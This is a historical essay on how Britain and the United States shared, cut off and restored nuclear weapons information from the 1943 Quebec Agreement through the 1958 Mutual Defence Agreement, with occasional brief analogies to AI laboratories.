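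On 25 May, Bush and Cherwell debated the exchange in front of Hopkins at the White House. The next day Churchill told Anderson that Roosevelt had agreed to resume it, on the understanding that the weapon would be ready in time for use in the war, according to the Churchill Archives Centre. Roosevelt had evidently decided without hearing about Bush and Cherwell's discussion. An editorial note to Bush (1943), in *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting, 3:30 p.m*, indicates that Roosevelt first learned of the discussion from Bush on 24 June. Even then, Roosevelt did not tell Bush that he had already promised Churchill to resume the exchange, so Bush kept applying the old policy.

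Churchill complained again on 9 July, and Hopkins advised Roosevelt that he had made "a firm commitment" and would have to go through with it. On 20 July Roosevelt ordered Bush to renew the full exchange, but Bush was in London on other business and did not see the order for ten days.

On 22 July, Bush and Stimson met Churchill, Cherwell and Anderson at 10 Downing Street. None of them knew that Roosevelt had decided in Britain's favour two days earlier. Stimson had spent the visit quarrelling with the British over the invasion of France and did not want another quarrel, so he was conciliatory. Churchill declared that he had no interest in the commercial side of atomic energy, and the meeting produced a five-point plan for an agreement. Churchill may therefore have given up Britain's commercial claims to get something Roosevelt had already granted. The Americans might have insisted on a commercial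 clause anyway, because the commercial issue was Bush's and Conant's main grievance.

Anderson turned the five points into a draft, took it to Washington on 5 August and went through it with Bush and Conant. The Americans were satisfied that its terms on exchanging information did not contradict their existing policy. Anderson's main gain was a joint committee to supervise the project. Conant disliked Anderson's proposals for exchanging information, so the negotiators left the details to the new committee. Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August.

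Kimball counts the Quebec Agreement as the third time Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed to share. Churchill had got Roosevelt's consent in June 1942 and again in May 1943, but nothing came of it because the people who held the information had no instructions, or could claim to have none. Unlike those earlier agreements, the Quebec Agreement had a written text and a body to carry it out.

News of the agreement still spread slowly. Four British scientists reached the United States on the day of the signing, expecting to start work, but nobody would talk to them and they went home. In a memorandum of 23 August, reprinted in *America at war! (1941--)*, Bush told Roosevelt that he was still waiting for instructions about interchange.

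### The agreement clause by clause

The *Quebec Agreement* has a preamble and five articles. In the first article, Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, which required no sacrifice because they were close allies.

In the second, they promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. On paper this was an extraordinary concession by the United States, which would own all the bombs but gave a foreign government a veto over their use. It was the one part of the agreement that troubled Stimson. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) emphasises that Britain gave formal authorisation before the bombing of Japan. But Churchill did not consult his cabinet or chiefs of staff, and Kimball describes him as casually initialling a note that told British officials to go along with whatever the Americans decided. Because he did not refuse, we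 don't know whether the United States would have respected the veto.

The third article barred both governments from giving third parties any information about Tube Alloys without mutual consent. This covered each country's own discoveries as well as what it had learned from the other, so Britain now needed American permission to share its own research. Bernstein regards the exclusion of the Soviet Union and a closer Anglo-American partnership as the agreement's two main effects. He links the exclusion to Roosevelt's fears of the previous December, since the president relaxed his policy only after Churchill assured him that Britain would not pass nuclear secrets to the Soviets or even tell them that the research existed.

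The fourth article let the president decide on what terms Britain could share in any postwar industrial or commercial advantages, because the United States was bearing most of the cost. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". The article set no other standard and no time limit, and gave Britain no right of appeal. A British government that wanted to build nuclear power stations after the war would need the president of the day to consider it fair.

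The fifth article set up the Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members (Stimson, Bush and Conant), two British and one Canadian. Canada had not signed the agreement, but it had uranium and housed the Montreal laboratory. The committee was to agree on the programme of work in the two countries, keep it under review, allocate scarce materials and settle questions about what the agreement meant. It had no voting rule, which suggests its members were expected to reach agreement or refer disputes to their governments.

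The same article divided interchange into three levels:

- Members of the committee and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything, on every part of the project.
- Scientists in research and development could exchange information in full, provided that they were "engaged in the same sections of the field".
- For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee would approve special arrangements in each field, as far as these seemed necessary or desirable to finish the bomb at the earliest moment.

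Conant had warned that it would be hard to share research freely while restricting development. The agreement's second level opened both to exchange and restricted only large plants, which are at least easier to recognise. It also opened bomb design, on which the December plan had allowed no exchange. This was the largest practical change, because it let British scientists into Los Alamos.

### Where the wording was loose

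The new text kept much of the old rule. A British scientist could have full access only to work on the "same sections" as his own, so Britain still had no claim to research in fields it had not entered. For large plants, the test was still whether sharing would help to finish the bomb quickly, which was consistent with Conant's position.

The agreement also did not specify who would define a section of the field, or whether the committee's British members could share what they learned at the first level with their own scientists. In practice the answers depended heavily on General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the American project and did not much like the British. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, explains in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the "ad hoc arrangements" for large plants gave Groves the language he needed to withhold information.

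Negotiations over the detailed rules lasted until 14 December 1943, nearly four months after the signing. The committee did little to check Groves. Stimson learned on the morning of its first meeting that he was its chairman, and it met only eight times in two years. A technical subcommittee could act without it whenever the subcommittee's own members all agreed.

The Montreal laboratory shows how the third level worked. In 1944 Britain and Canada wanted to build a heavy-water reactor in Canada, though the reactor was unlikely to affect the war. Groves agreed to supply the heavy water and to share data from the American research reactors. He would not share data from the production reactors at Hanford, Washington, or anything about plutonium's chemistry and how to separate it from other elements. The committee approved these terms in September. The British still learned a good deal about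 plutonium later at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein notes, although they were almost completely shut out of Hanford.

### Generous terms or dictated ones

Historians disagree about how to read the agreement. Bernstein's account supports the view that Roosevelt was generous, giving Britain a veto and a share of the secrets when he had little need of its help. Roosevelt overrode Bush and Conant, who opposed a closer atomic alliance because Britain was contributing little and because they feared that a partnership with Churchill would make it harder to reach an understanding with the Soviet Union later. Roosevelt's advisers had told him how powerful the bomb might be, and he kept to the same policy in 1944, so Bernstein rejects the idea that Churchill simply charmed him into signing something he didn't understand. Hewlett and Anderson (1962) likewise conclude in *The New World*, the official American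 history, that both leaders knew they were dealing with something more important than the war against Germany.

Bush believed that Roosevelt had bypassed him. In September 1944, after Roosevelt again discussed atomic relations with the British before consulting him, Bush complained in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive) that the president had done "an almost parallel thing" at Quebec the year before.

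The other reading is that the stronger side dictated the terms. The Americans conceded almost nothing on interchange beyond what they were already prepared to allow, and they got the commercial clause they wanted. Norris thinks that by 1943 the Americans did not need British help at all, and that they formed committees and accepted scientific teams to keep up good relations between allies. Brown more neutrally describes the agreement as a "pooling of effort" that ended a standoff, but he also says Britain had nothing like the means to go on alone.

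Part of the disagreement is about how much the British contributed. The larger their contribution, the harder it is to see access as a gift rather than the return of something the Americans should never have withheld. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, finds that British writers have tended to overstate their country's role and American writers to understate it. The official history of the American project called Britain's contribution "in no sense vital", while British claims went as far as crediting Britain with inventing the bomb. The standard histories on both sides are also official. Hewlett was chief historian of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, whose officials could ask for changes to his text, and Margaret Gowing, who wrote *Britain and atomic energy, 1939-1945*, was historian and archivist of its British counterpart.

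Each reading fits part of the agreement. The promises about using the bomb were generous, as Britain had too little left to offer to win them by bargaining. The United States dictated the commercial clause, or at least Churchill offered it from a position of weakness. The terms for exchanging information gave Britain less than it had in 1941 but much more than it was getting in the spring of 1943.

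Churchill thought the Quebec Agreement was the best he could do. In May 1944 he wrote to Cherwell that later generations might judge him "too confiding", but that only people who knew the mood among officials below the president could understand why he had agreed. Above all, he wanted Britain to have its own bomb after the war. Gowing found that the idea of an independent British deterrent was already well established by the time of Quebec. Churchill gave up a share in power stations that nobody had yet built in exchange for a place for British scientists in bomb design, which was worth more for that purpose.

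He got no promise that the sharing would last. The preamble referred to "the present War", and although the fourth article looked ahead to peacetime commerce, the text did not provide for interchange after victory. Arneson, writing for the State Department a decade later, thought the agreement's sole object had been to finish the bomb as quickly as possible during the war. The agreement also remained secret from the U.S. Congress until 1947, so the legislators who would decide whether to continue the exchange did not know that Roosevelt had promised Britain anything.

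## Why did the United States cut Britain off in 1946?

Roosevelt and Churchill discussed postwar sharing at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park on 19 September 1944. They initialled an aide-mémoire, a short written record of their conversation, which promised "full collaboration" on Tube Alloys for military and commercial purposes after the defeat of Japan, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper this was a better promise than Britain had received at Quebec, because it covered peacetime and commerce and neither government could end it alone.

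In the same document, the two leaders refused to tell the world about the bomb and called for enquiries into the activities of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). Bohr had urged both of them to disclose the secret before it damaged relations with the Soviet Union.

Very few people knew about the aide-mémoire. Roosevelt kept one copy, and another went to his chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, to hand to Cherwell. Bush found out several days later, when Roosevelt asked him for a briefing. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush feared that the president would open a full exchange with Britain without consulting his own atomic experts.

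After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, so Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill explained in the accompanying note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, that a special section of the Air Ministry had photographed the document and a trusted officer had flown it out.

Churchill also thought he had Roosevelt's consent to a British bomb. In February 1945, aboard an American warship at Alexandria, he read the president a proposal for Britain to develop one after the war. Kimball cites Churchill's own record that Roosevelt "made no objection of any kind". But Roosevelt often let visitors think he agreed with them, so this was weak evidence of consent.

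### Two documents in two days

By the autumn of 1945, Harry Truman had succeeded Roosevelt, and Clement Attlee had replaced Churchill after Labour won the July election. The exchange had also stopped. Attlee later wrote that when the war ended, the Americans told Britain they could send no more information until the governments had made new arrangements. He went to Washington in November partly to restart the exchange.

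On 15 November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, issued a public declaration proposing a United Nations commission to control atomic energy (Truman Library, 1945; *Cablegram from Addison to Chifley*). They also said they were "not convinced" that it would help to spread specialised information about industrial uses before there were enforceable safeguards, because a bomb programme relied on largely the same methods.

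The next day the three leaders privately signed a second document, whose three points Arneson quotes. They wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy", agreed that the Combined Policy Committee should continue in a suitable form, and asked the committee to recommend how to arrange this. The two documents were compatible if the three countries meant to share only with one another, which was how Attlee read them, but Truman came to think they contradicted each other.

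At first the Americans seemed to accept a broad reading. In December, the committee asked General Groves, the British diplomat Roger Makins and a Canadian colleague to draft an executive agreement, which a president can sign without the Senate's consent. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor as Secretary of War, stressed that the new text would replace the Quebec Agreement completely. Britain would no longer need the president's approval for commercial uses of atomic energy. The American draft that followed also provided for full and effective cooperation in exchanging the information each country needed for its own programme.

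### The treaty problem and the British reactors

While the committee was considering this draft, its American members raised Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which requires member states to register new agreements so that the UN can publish them. The Quebec Agreement predated the Charter and could stay secret, but a replacement would have to be published. The Americans worried that publication would damage the talks on international control. Other governments might well doubt the three countries' offer to put the bomb under UN control if those countries had just agreed to share the technology among themselves.

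Meanwhile Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium for research and for eventual industrial or military use. Arneson reports that this raised the question "very sharply" for the Americans. They did not want to help build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. The military concern was reasonable, since an enemy might capture the plants or the plutonium, but it also let the Americans treat a British bomb programme as a danger to avoid.

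In April 1946 the British suggested avoiding the treaty problem by simply recording in the committee's minutes that cooperation would continue until the UN talks were over. The Americans replied that this would still change the basis of the Quebec Agreement and so would have to be reported to the UN. The Canadian member agreed, and on 15 April the committee reached deadlock.

The legal difficulty was real, but the governments could avoid it when they wanted to. In January 1948 they adopted the modus vivendi as an agreed minute of the same committee, a method very close to the one the British had proposed. By then the UN talks were making no progress, so secrecy was less embarrassing, and the Americans wanted a larger share of the uranium ore.

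### What did "full and effective" mean?

Attlee cabled Truman the day after the deadlock, arguing that "full and effective cooperation" had to mean at least a full interchange of information and a fair division of materials. The United States had most of the engineering knowledge only because the allies had agreed during the war to put the big plants there, so he thought cooperation had to include that knowledge.

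In *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs, Truman quotes his reply of 20 April. He wrote that everyone agreed the Quebec Agreement had not obliged the United States to give Britain plant designs or help it build and run plants after the war. The only question was whether the November memorandum did, and its language was "very general". He said nobody had told him it was meant to, and he would not have signed it if they had. He also did not want people to say that "on the morning following" the public declaration he had secretly agreed to help another country build an atomic plant. According to Arneson's summary, Truman held that the memorandum's wording covered only basic scientific information.

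Attlee did not reply until 7 June, when he sent a long history of the project. He wrote that Roosevelt had proposed coordinating the work in 1941, and that Britain had helped the American programme "in the confident belief" that it would have free access to what the Americans learned. This arrangement had let Britain concentrate on radar and jet engines. He argued that the Quebec Agreement had not ruled out sharing information about large plants, and that the British had made clear in the recent talks that they meant to build some. He also asked why the two governments should stop pooling information when they were still pooling raw materials. According to Arneson, Attlee complained that the Americans were more willing to cooperate when they were the ones who benefited.

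Attlee had the better case on the wording. The memorandum referred to cooperation "in the field of atomic energy" and did not limit it to science. The American draft, which included exchanging information for each country's programme, is hard to reconcile with Truman's narrow reading. Truman's account of what he intended is still believable, because the memorandum was three sentences long and left the arrangements to a committee. He and Attlee could easily have signed it with different things in mind.

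Truman's argument about the wartime promises was weaker. He started from the Quebec Agreement, and the passages of his reply that he published do not mention the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, which had promised full collaboration after the war for military and commercial purposes. His government had held a photograph of the aide-mémoire since the previous summer.

Attlee somewhat flattered Britain when he told Truman that the British had voluntarily given up atomic projects at home during the war, since Britain could not have finished them in time. Still, the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt signed, attributed America's heavy burden of production to "a wise division of war effort". That wording supported Attlee's claim that the American plants were part of a shared undertaking.

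Canada, the third signatory, avoided taking sides. Attlee urged King to take a strong position on what the phrase meant, but King declined. A Canadian diplomat wrote that Canada's conduct showed King's understanding of it. Canada had given the Americans full information on all its atomic work, and an American official was permanently stationed at its Chalk River plant. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, saw this reply as a way to avoid giving any interpretation. But the letter helped Attlee a little, because it showed that Canada was already sharing information about a plant as well as basic science.

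Truman's distinction between science and plants matched the one the American government applied to the rest of the world. Guidance for the Joint Chiefs of Staff's representatives at the UN, in the US State Department's records, allowed normal exchange of basic science but no sharing of specialised technology until satisfactory safeguards were in place. On Truman's reading, Britain would get little more from its wartime partnership than the United States was willing to offer every country.

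The Americans were asking Attlee to wait for safeguards that he, too, doubted would work. In May 1946 he told Commonwealth leaders that he was sceptical about control through international inspectors, according to the *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* published by DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry.

### The McMahon Act

Truman did not answer the June cable. He explains in his memoirs that he could not state a policy to Britain until Congress had acted, although he could already see that any bill it passed would seriously restrict cooperation.

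Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut had introduced the bill in December 1945. It was mainly about who should control atomic energy inside the United States, and its first version was liberal enough about research that scientists broadly supported it. The senators on McMahon's committee argued for months over whether civilians or soldiers should guard the secret of the bomb. According to TIME's *The Congress*, they agreed only that the United States should keep the secret, though scientists insisted there wasn't one.

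In February 1946 the public learned that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of a spy ring. McMahon called a closed session, at which Groves revealed that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed information about the bomb project to Soviet agents. Conservatives in Congress then toughened the bill and renamed its "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information".

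The new section created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the fissionable material for them, and using that material to generate power. Information belonged to the category because of its subject, no matter who had discovered it, and stayed there until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it was safe to publish. Lawyers later called this doctrine "born secret".

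Congress also prohibited any exchange with other nations about industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data to give a foreign country an advantage could go to prison for twenty years. The Act made no exception for allies, so Britain had no better claim to Restricted Data than the Soviet Union did. Under Conant's wartime rule, sharing had at least depended on what Britain could use.

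The Senate passed the bill on 1 June without a recorded vote. The House passed it on 20 July by 265 to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

*Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State (Acheson)* describes a visit from Makins in early 1947. Britain would have liked each country's representatives to examine everything the other was doing, but Makins accepted that the Act ruled this out. He asked instead for help with twelve or fourteen obstacles, mostly at Chalk River, each of which might delay an operation by six months or more. He admitted that most of them concerned know-how. He also suggested that the Act might apply only to discoveries made after it passed, but Acheson could see no legal basis for that.

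The cutoff affected even open research. British scientists could not take part in the University of California's work on cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for physics experiments, because the university was also doing secret work. An AI company that runs safety and capabilities research in the same building could face a similar problem with foreign visitors.

### Why the exchange ended

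British and American politicians later blamed the cutoff on the secrecy of the wartime agreements. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement. In *Mr. Lovett's remarks to JCCAE*, a 1948 draft statement to the congressional committee on atomic energy, Lovett conceded that the committee's members had not previously known about the cooperation.

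But Congress had some public information about the wartime arrangements, enough to give legislators reason to ask for more. In the autumn of 1945 a British MP, Raymond Blackburn, alleged in the House of Commons that a secret agreement at Quebec had given the United States a virtual monopoly of industrial atomic development. A newspaper report in the Papers Past archive carried the claim. At about the same time, Truman said publicly that Britain, Canada and the United States were equal partners. Hansard (1951) records MPs still quoting his words.

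The full text also probably would not have changed many votes. TIME's *International Safety in a Package* reports that in December 1945 leading senators were already warning Secretary of State James Byrnes that his plan for international control would release too much information before there were real safeguards. Some might have made an exception for Britain if they had known of a signed promise, but others might have been angry that Roosevelt had made one without telling them.

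The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. American officials stopped the exchange when the war ended, and Truman refused to share plant information in April 1946, before either house had voted. Congress's ignorance helps explain why the Act made no exception for Britain, but the president's refusal must have had other causes. In June 1947, Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, complained that the United States had not kept the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* records Douglas's reply that the law prohibited a full exchange. The law did prohibit it by then, but the refusal came first. Truman (1946) also helped the bill along by urging McMahon in February to get legislation passed "with utmost speed", while his government knew of promises that the bill might break.

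News of espionage came too late to have stopped the exchange in 1945, but it helps explain why a fairly liberal bill became a strict one, and why few members of Congress would have wanted to defend sharing with Britain that spring. Nunn May was British, so his case seemed to confirm the old American fear that a secret shared with Britain would not stay secret.

The end of the war best explains the timing. Japan's surrender removed the only reason Bush and Conant had accepted for sharing secrets with an ally, and officials could stop sending information without deciding to break with Britain. Kimball considers the McMahon Act "more a symptom than a cause" of the decline in relations. He cites Robin Edmonds, who observed that American records from 1945 to 1950 show no recognition of Anglo-American leadership of the world. But the end of the war cannot explain why cooperation stopped in some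 fields and continued in others.

American advantage better explains the cutoff. The two countries kept buying uranium together, which helped the United States, while the Americans withheld the plant information that would mainly have helped Britain. Roitto's (2015) dissertation on British atomic policy concludes that the Americans seem to have used "atomic diplomacy" against Britain to improve their own position. Kimball similarly describes the Act as an attempt to make the American monopoly permanent.

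Commercial advantage was probably a small part of the reason, because in December 1945 the Americans were ready to give up their control over British commercial uses of atomic energy. They were much more protective of the knowledge needed to make plutonium, which would have let Britain build its own bomb sooner. The security argument about exposed reactors led to the same refusal, so we cannot tell from the documents how much the Americans feared losing the plants to an enemy and how much they preferred to be the only country with the bomb.

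## How was nuclear sharing restored by 1958?

After 1946 Britain still had uranium ore that the United States needed. Most of it came from the Belgian Congo, and the two countries bought it through a joint agency. In July 1946 they agreed to split all new ore equally for the time being. Britain's programme was too young to use its half, so the ore piled up. By the end of 1947 a plant at Springfields, in Lancashire, was storing about 1,900 tons for the joint agency, and Britain had another 1,350 tons for its own use. The American programme was by then running short.

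### Ore for information

In November 1947 the Truman administration decided to reopen talks, after consulting Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Arneson lists five American aims. Four were about ore: moving the British stockpile, getting a satisfactory share of the Congo's production, limiting how much Britain could store, and having British support in buying from South Africa. The fifth was to tidy up the wartime agreements, and none was to give Britain information. The State Department saw room for a mutually useful exchange of information but agreed that the Americans should not offer to link it to raw materials. It also opposed making American aid to Europe conditional on uranium.

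The British negotiators arrived with instructions from their cabinet not to ship any of the stockpile. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, described to the Joint Committee how the British changed their minds. The Americans explained how short of ore they were and argued that no Western country could feel secure if the bomb programme slowed down. Midway through the talks, the British went home to present these arguments to their ministers, and they came back ready to agree.

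Under the modus vivendi of 7 January 1948, the United States got all the Congo's ore for two years, plus 250 tons already on their way to Britain. It could also take up to 2,547 tons from Britain's stockpile if it needed more. The Quebec Agreement ended, and with it Britain's veto over the use of the bomb. In return, Britain got information exchange in nine areas and was freed from the clause that let the US president set the terms for its commercial use of atomic energy.

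The subjects for exchange included health and safety, radioisotopes (radioactive materials for medicine and research), the detection of distant nuclear explosions, experience with low-power research reactors, and the design of reactors that run on natural uranium. A permanent subcommittee, with Bush as one of its American members, would consider what to exchange. The Americans judged exchanges by whether they would promote U.S. national security under the 1946 Act. Lovett assured the Joint Committee that the terms seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" and that "We stand to learn more than we give."

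In practice, the Americans had linked ore and information, since both were in the same package. But Britain was giving up ore it could not get back, in return for information that would arrive over several years and only as far as American officials thought the law allowed. Once the ore had gone, Britain had little left to bargain with if the information was disappointing.

Cooperation was disappointing. Arneson conceded that the United States had been more restrictive than Britain would have liked, and blamed the 1946 Act. The eighth area on the list shows why officials could read it so differently. According to State Department records, it covered natural uranium reactors "in which the power generated is not wasted", so on paper it was about generating electricity. But a natural uranium reactor makes plutonium whether or not anyone uses its heat, and American officials were still unwilling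 to help with plutonium production.

Cooperation on detecting distant explosions went better. Both countries wanted to know when the Soviet Union tested a bomb, and neither would learn how to build one by helping the other detect tests. Michael Goodman, a historian of atomic intelligence, traces all later cooperation in that field to the modus vivendi.

### An offer of American bombs

In 1949 the Americans proposed making atomic bombs available to Britain if Britain cut back its own programme. Britain would store only the components that its war plans required, and the rest would stay in North America. Under one plan, which the Defense Department supported, Britain would send its plutonium to the United States to be made into weapons.

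This would have given Britain bombs well before its own target date of late 1952. The British refused because they thought a first-class power should not depend on another country for such an important weapon. They offered to limit their programme in return for American bombs, but influential Americans opposed any such deal, including Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and Senators Hickenlooper and Vandenberg of the Joint Committee. On 2 February 1950 the British authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs for spying, and the proposal died.

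Brown argues that Britain built its own bomb partly because it distrusted the United States and wanted to remain a great power, and partly because it feared the Soviet Union. The distrust was reasonable after 1946, because a president or Congress that had stopped sending information could also stop sending bombs. If Britain had run down its laboratories, it would then have had neither. Britain's decision to build its own bomb also mattered in 1958, when Congress made a country's own progress on nuclear weapons the condition for sharing weapon designs with it.

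### A bomb, and still no exchange

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb in Western Australia on 3 October 1952. The bomb was more advanced than the American bombs of 1946, but British technology was still several years behind America's. On 1 November the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses an ordinary atomic explosion to set off a far larger one. The Joint Committee saw little benefit in sharing with Britain.

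President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, was much more sympathetic. He thought the 1946 Act was a terrible law and said he was ashamed of it. His officials wanted to tell allies more but feared the information would leak. A policy paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* assumed that "the rate of leakage to the Soviet Union" would be very high, and recommended keeping information about how to use atomic weapons strictly in military channels.

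Congress replaced the 1946 law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The new Act allowed the government to give allies restricted data for defence planning, training and judging what an enemy could do. It still prohibited sharing anything that would reveal important information about the design or manufacture of a weapon's nuclear parts. Britain and the United States signed an agreement on these terms on 15 June 1955. The agreement was of little use to British weapon designers, but it suited a plan for British aircraft to carry American bombs in wartime, since the Royal Air Force had to know how big and heavy the bombs were and how they would fall.

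A year later Eisenhower also tried to share nuclear propulsion for submarines. His attorney general had ruled in January 1956 that this was legal, and the two governments signed an agreement in June. The Joint Committee objected, though its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, accepted that the negotiators had acted in good faith and attributed the dispute to "honest differences of opinion" about the 1954 Act. Anderson (1956) also told the president that the committee did not object to sharing the design of small "package power" reactors, which had immediate non-military uses. With an election coming in November, Eisenhower withdrew the offer.

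### Sputnik

Relations got worse in the autumn of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and Eisenhower opposed them. Harold Macmillan became prime minister in January 1957 and met Eisenhower in Bermuda in March, where they discussed basing American medium-range missiles in Britain. The plan gave the Americans a new reason to want good relations, because the missiles could reach the Soviet Union from Britain but not from the United States.

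Britain was also trying to build a hydrogen bomb. Its first two thermonuclear tests, in May and June 1957, gave disappointing yields of 0.3 and 0.2 megatons, and some historians have argued that the devices tested were not hydrogen bombs.

On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans learned that they were behind in at least one important technology. Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, visited Macmillan on 9 October. The next day, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the correspondence, Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, urging that the two countries pool their resources.

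At almost the same time, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. Macmillan feared that a full account of the accident would alarm Congress and ruin his chance of getting American secrets, so he played down the danger. He had spare copies of the report destroyed and the printers' type broken up. An AI developer that had to show a good safety record before joining an exchange would have the same reason to hide accidents, which are among the things its partners would most need to know about.

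Macmillan and Eisenhower met in Washington from 23 to 25 October. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks lists nuclear weapons information among the subjects. The two leaders issued a Declaration of Common Purpose, which Macmillan would have liked to call a declaration of interdependence. Eisenhower also promised to ask Congress to change the law. In the House of Commons debate of 29 October, the Labour leader Hugh Gaitskell thought the scientific exchange was the valuable part of the talks, but said there might be difficulties until Congress acted (Hansard, 1957).

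Eisenhower did withhold some information, telling Macmillan that about four applications were so secret that very few people in his own government knew of them. He would share these only if the Soviets had found out about them, because he saw little point in keeping a secret from an ally once the enemy had it. He thought the Soviets already knew about two.

On 8 November Britain tested another thermonuclear device, and this one worked as its designers had hoped.

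### What each government wanted

The British wanted the weight, dimensions, firing sequence and safety features of American weapons, so that their bombers could carry American bombs and their missiles could carry American warheads. The Americans had not agreed among themselves what to give. Dulles worried that a special arrangement with Britain would annoy other allies. Strauss doubted that the Joint Committee would accept the sharing of hydrogen bomb secrets, and suggested wording the amendments vaguely enough to give the president leeway without provoking the committee. Strauss had resisted sharing in 1949, but he changed his mind, partly because he got on well with Edwin Plowden, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, with whom he led the group working on the exchange.

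Submarines raised a more practical problem, which was the time it took to answer British questions. Eisenhower had let British naval officers study the American nuclear submarine programme from early 1957. By October Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran it, felt that their questions were delaying his work on missile submarines, and by December the British were complaining that he took too long to answer. Rickover suggested that the American manufacturer sell Britain a complete reactor, which would spare him from explaining it and save Britain a great deal of money. The British government agreed.

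The administration sent its proposals to the Joint Committee in January 1958. Eisenhower had asked for freedom to cooperate with all NATO members, but members of Congress worried about the spread of nuclear weapons and limited the exchange of design information. In June, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dulles told Macmillan that the result was satisfactory, though not quite what the administration had wanted.

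Eisenhower signed the amended Act on 2 July, and Dulles and the British minister in Washington, Lord Hood, signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* explains that any agreement had to lie before Congress for 30 days if submitted in 1958 but 60 days if submitted later, which gave them a reason to hurry. The agreement came into force on 4 August.

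### The "substantial progress" test

The condition that Congress added is still in American law, in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* and the section that follows it. The president may exchange restricted data about atomic weapons with another country only if that country "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The information must also be "necessary to improve its atomic weapon design, development, or fabrication capability". The country must be contributing substantially to a shared defence arrangement, and the president must decide that sharing will promote American security without unreasonable risk.

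The reasoning behind the first condition was that a country that can already build a weapon gains less from being told how. If Britain had already tested hydrogen bombs, American information might make them lighter or cheaper, but Congress would not add to the number of countries that had the bomb by sharing it. In 1958 only Britain qualified. Within a year the United States also signed much more restricted agreements with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey.

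The "substantial progress" test limits how much the recipient can gain, but it does not prevent a gain, and the second condition requires one. Congress was content for Britain to have better bombs, but not the Soviet Union, which had made more progress than Britain. The defence condition excluded the Soviets, and without it the test would have favoured America's most dangerous rival. Applied to AI, the test would only suggest that telling an advanced Chinese laboratory something it mostly knew would make less difference than telling a beginner. It could not show that the remaining difference was acceptable.

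The test also rewarded countries for building weapons, since an ally that had held back got nothing. Critics later blamed the agreement for encouraging other countries, above all France, to get their own bomb, but this is hard to prove or disprove.

The agreement, in the United Nations Treaty Series, repeats the words of the Act and states that both countries have made substantial progress. The two governments decide together what information is necessary on defence plans, training, intelligence about enemies, delivery systems and military reactors, but the country that has weapon design information decides after consulting the other. Neither country may transfer a complete atomic weapon.

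Several clauses deal with problems that had troubled the wartime partners. Each country may cooperate with others on defence and needs permission only to pass on what it received from its partner, whereas the Quebec Agreement had barred Britain from sharing even its own discoveries. Each must protect the other's secrets at least as strictly as it did when the agreement began. If one country uses the other's secret information to make an invention, the country that supplied the information gets the rights to the invention in its own territory, so it can benefit years after sharing.

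The agreement would last until both countries agreed to end it, much as the Hyde Park aide-mémoire had promised, but after ten years either could stop the exchange of information by giving a year's notice. More importantly, unlike in 1944, an American law authorised the exchange and Congress had seen the text.

### The first meetings

British and American weapon designers met in Washington on 27 and 28 August 1958. The Americans described nine of their weapons, including each one's size, yield, electrical design and amount of nuclear material, and the methods that kept the weapons from exploding by accident. The British described seven of their own and then two small fission devices.

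The Americans had expected to give more than they received. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee* (1958) records that during the first meeting it "became obvious" that British research was advanced in both fission and thermonuclear weapons, and that some of it would probably help the United States. Macmillan was delighted and wrote in his diary that Britain was ahead in some respects.

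At a second meeting, in Albuquerque in mid-September, the Americans handed over blueprints, material specifications and experimental data, and the British did the same for several of their designs. Afterwards the Commission judged that the British two-stage hydrogen bombs roughly matched American knowledge in 1954–55. In one other field, it rated British knowledge as equal to or slightly better than its own in 1956. It did not want to copy any complete British weapon, but was interested in particular developments. John Corner, a British physicist, estimated that his side had gained two years.

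The exchange was clearly reciprocal at this stage. Britain invited the Americans to watch its tests at Christmas Island, in the Pacific, and two scientists from Los Alamos went in September. The Americans invited British observers to Nevada for a week in October. Britain also changed its test programme because the Americans were more interested in one version of a three-stage bomb than in the version Britain had planned to fire.

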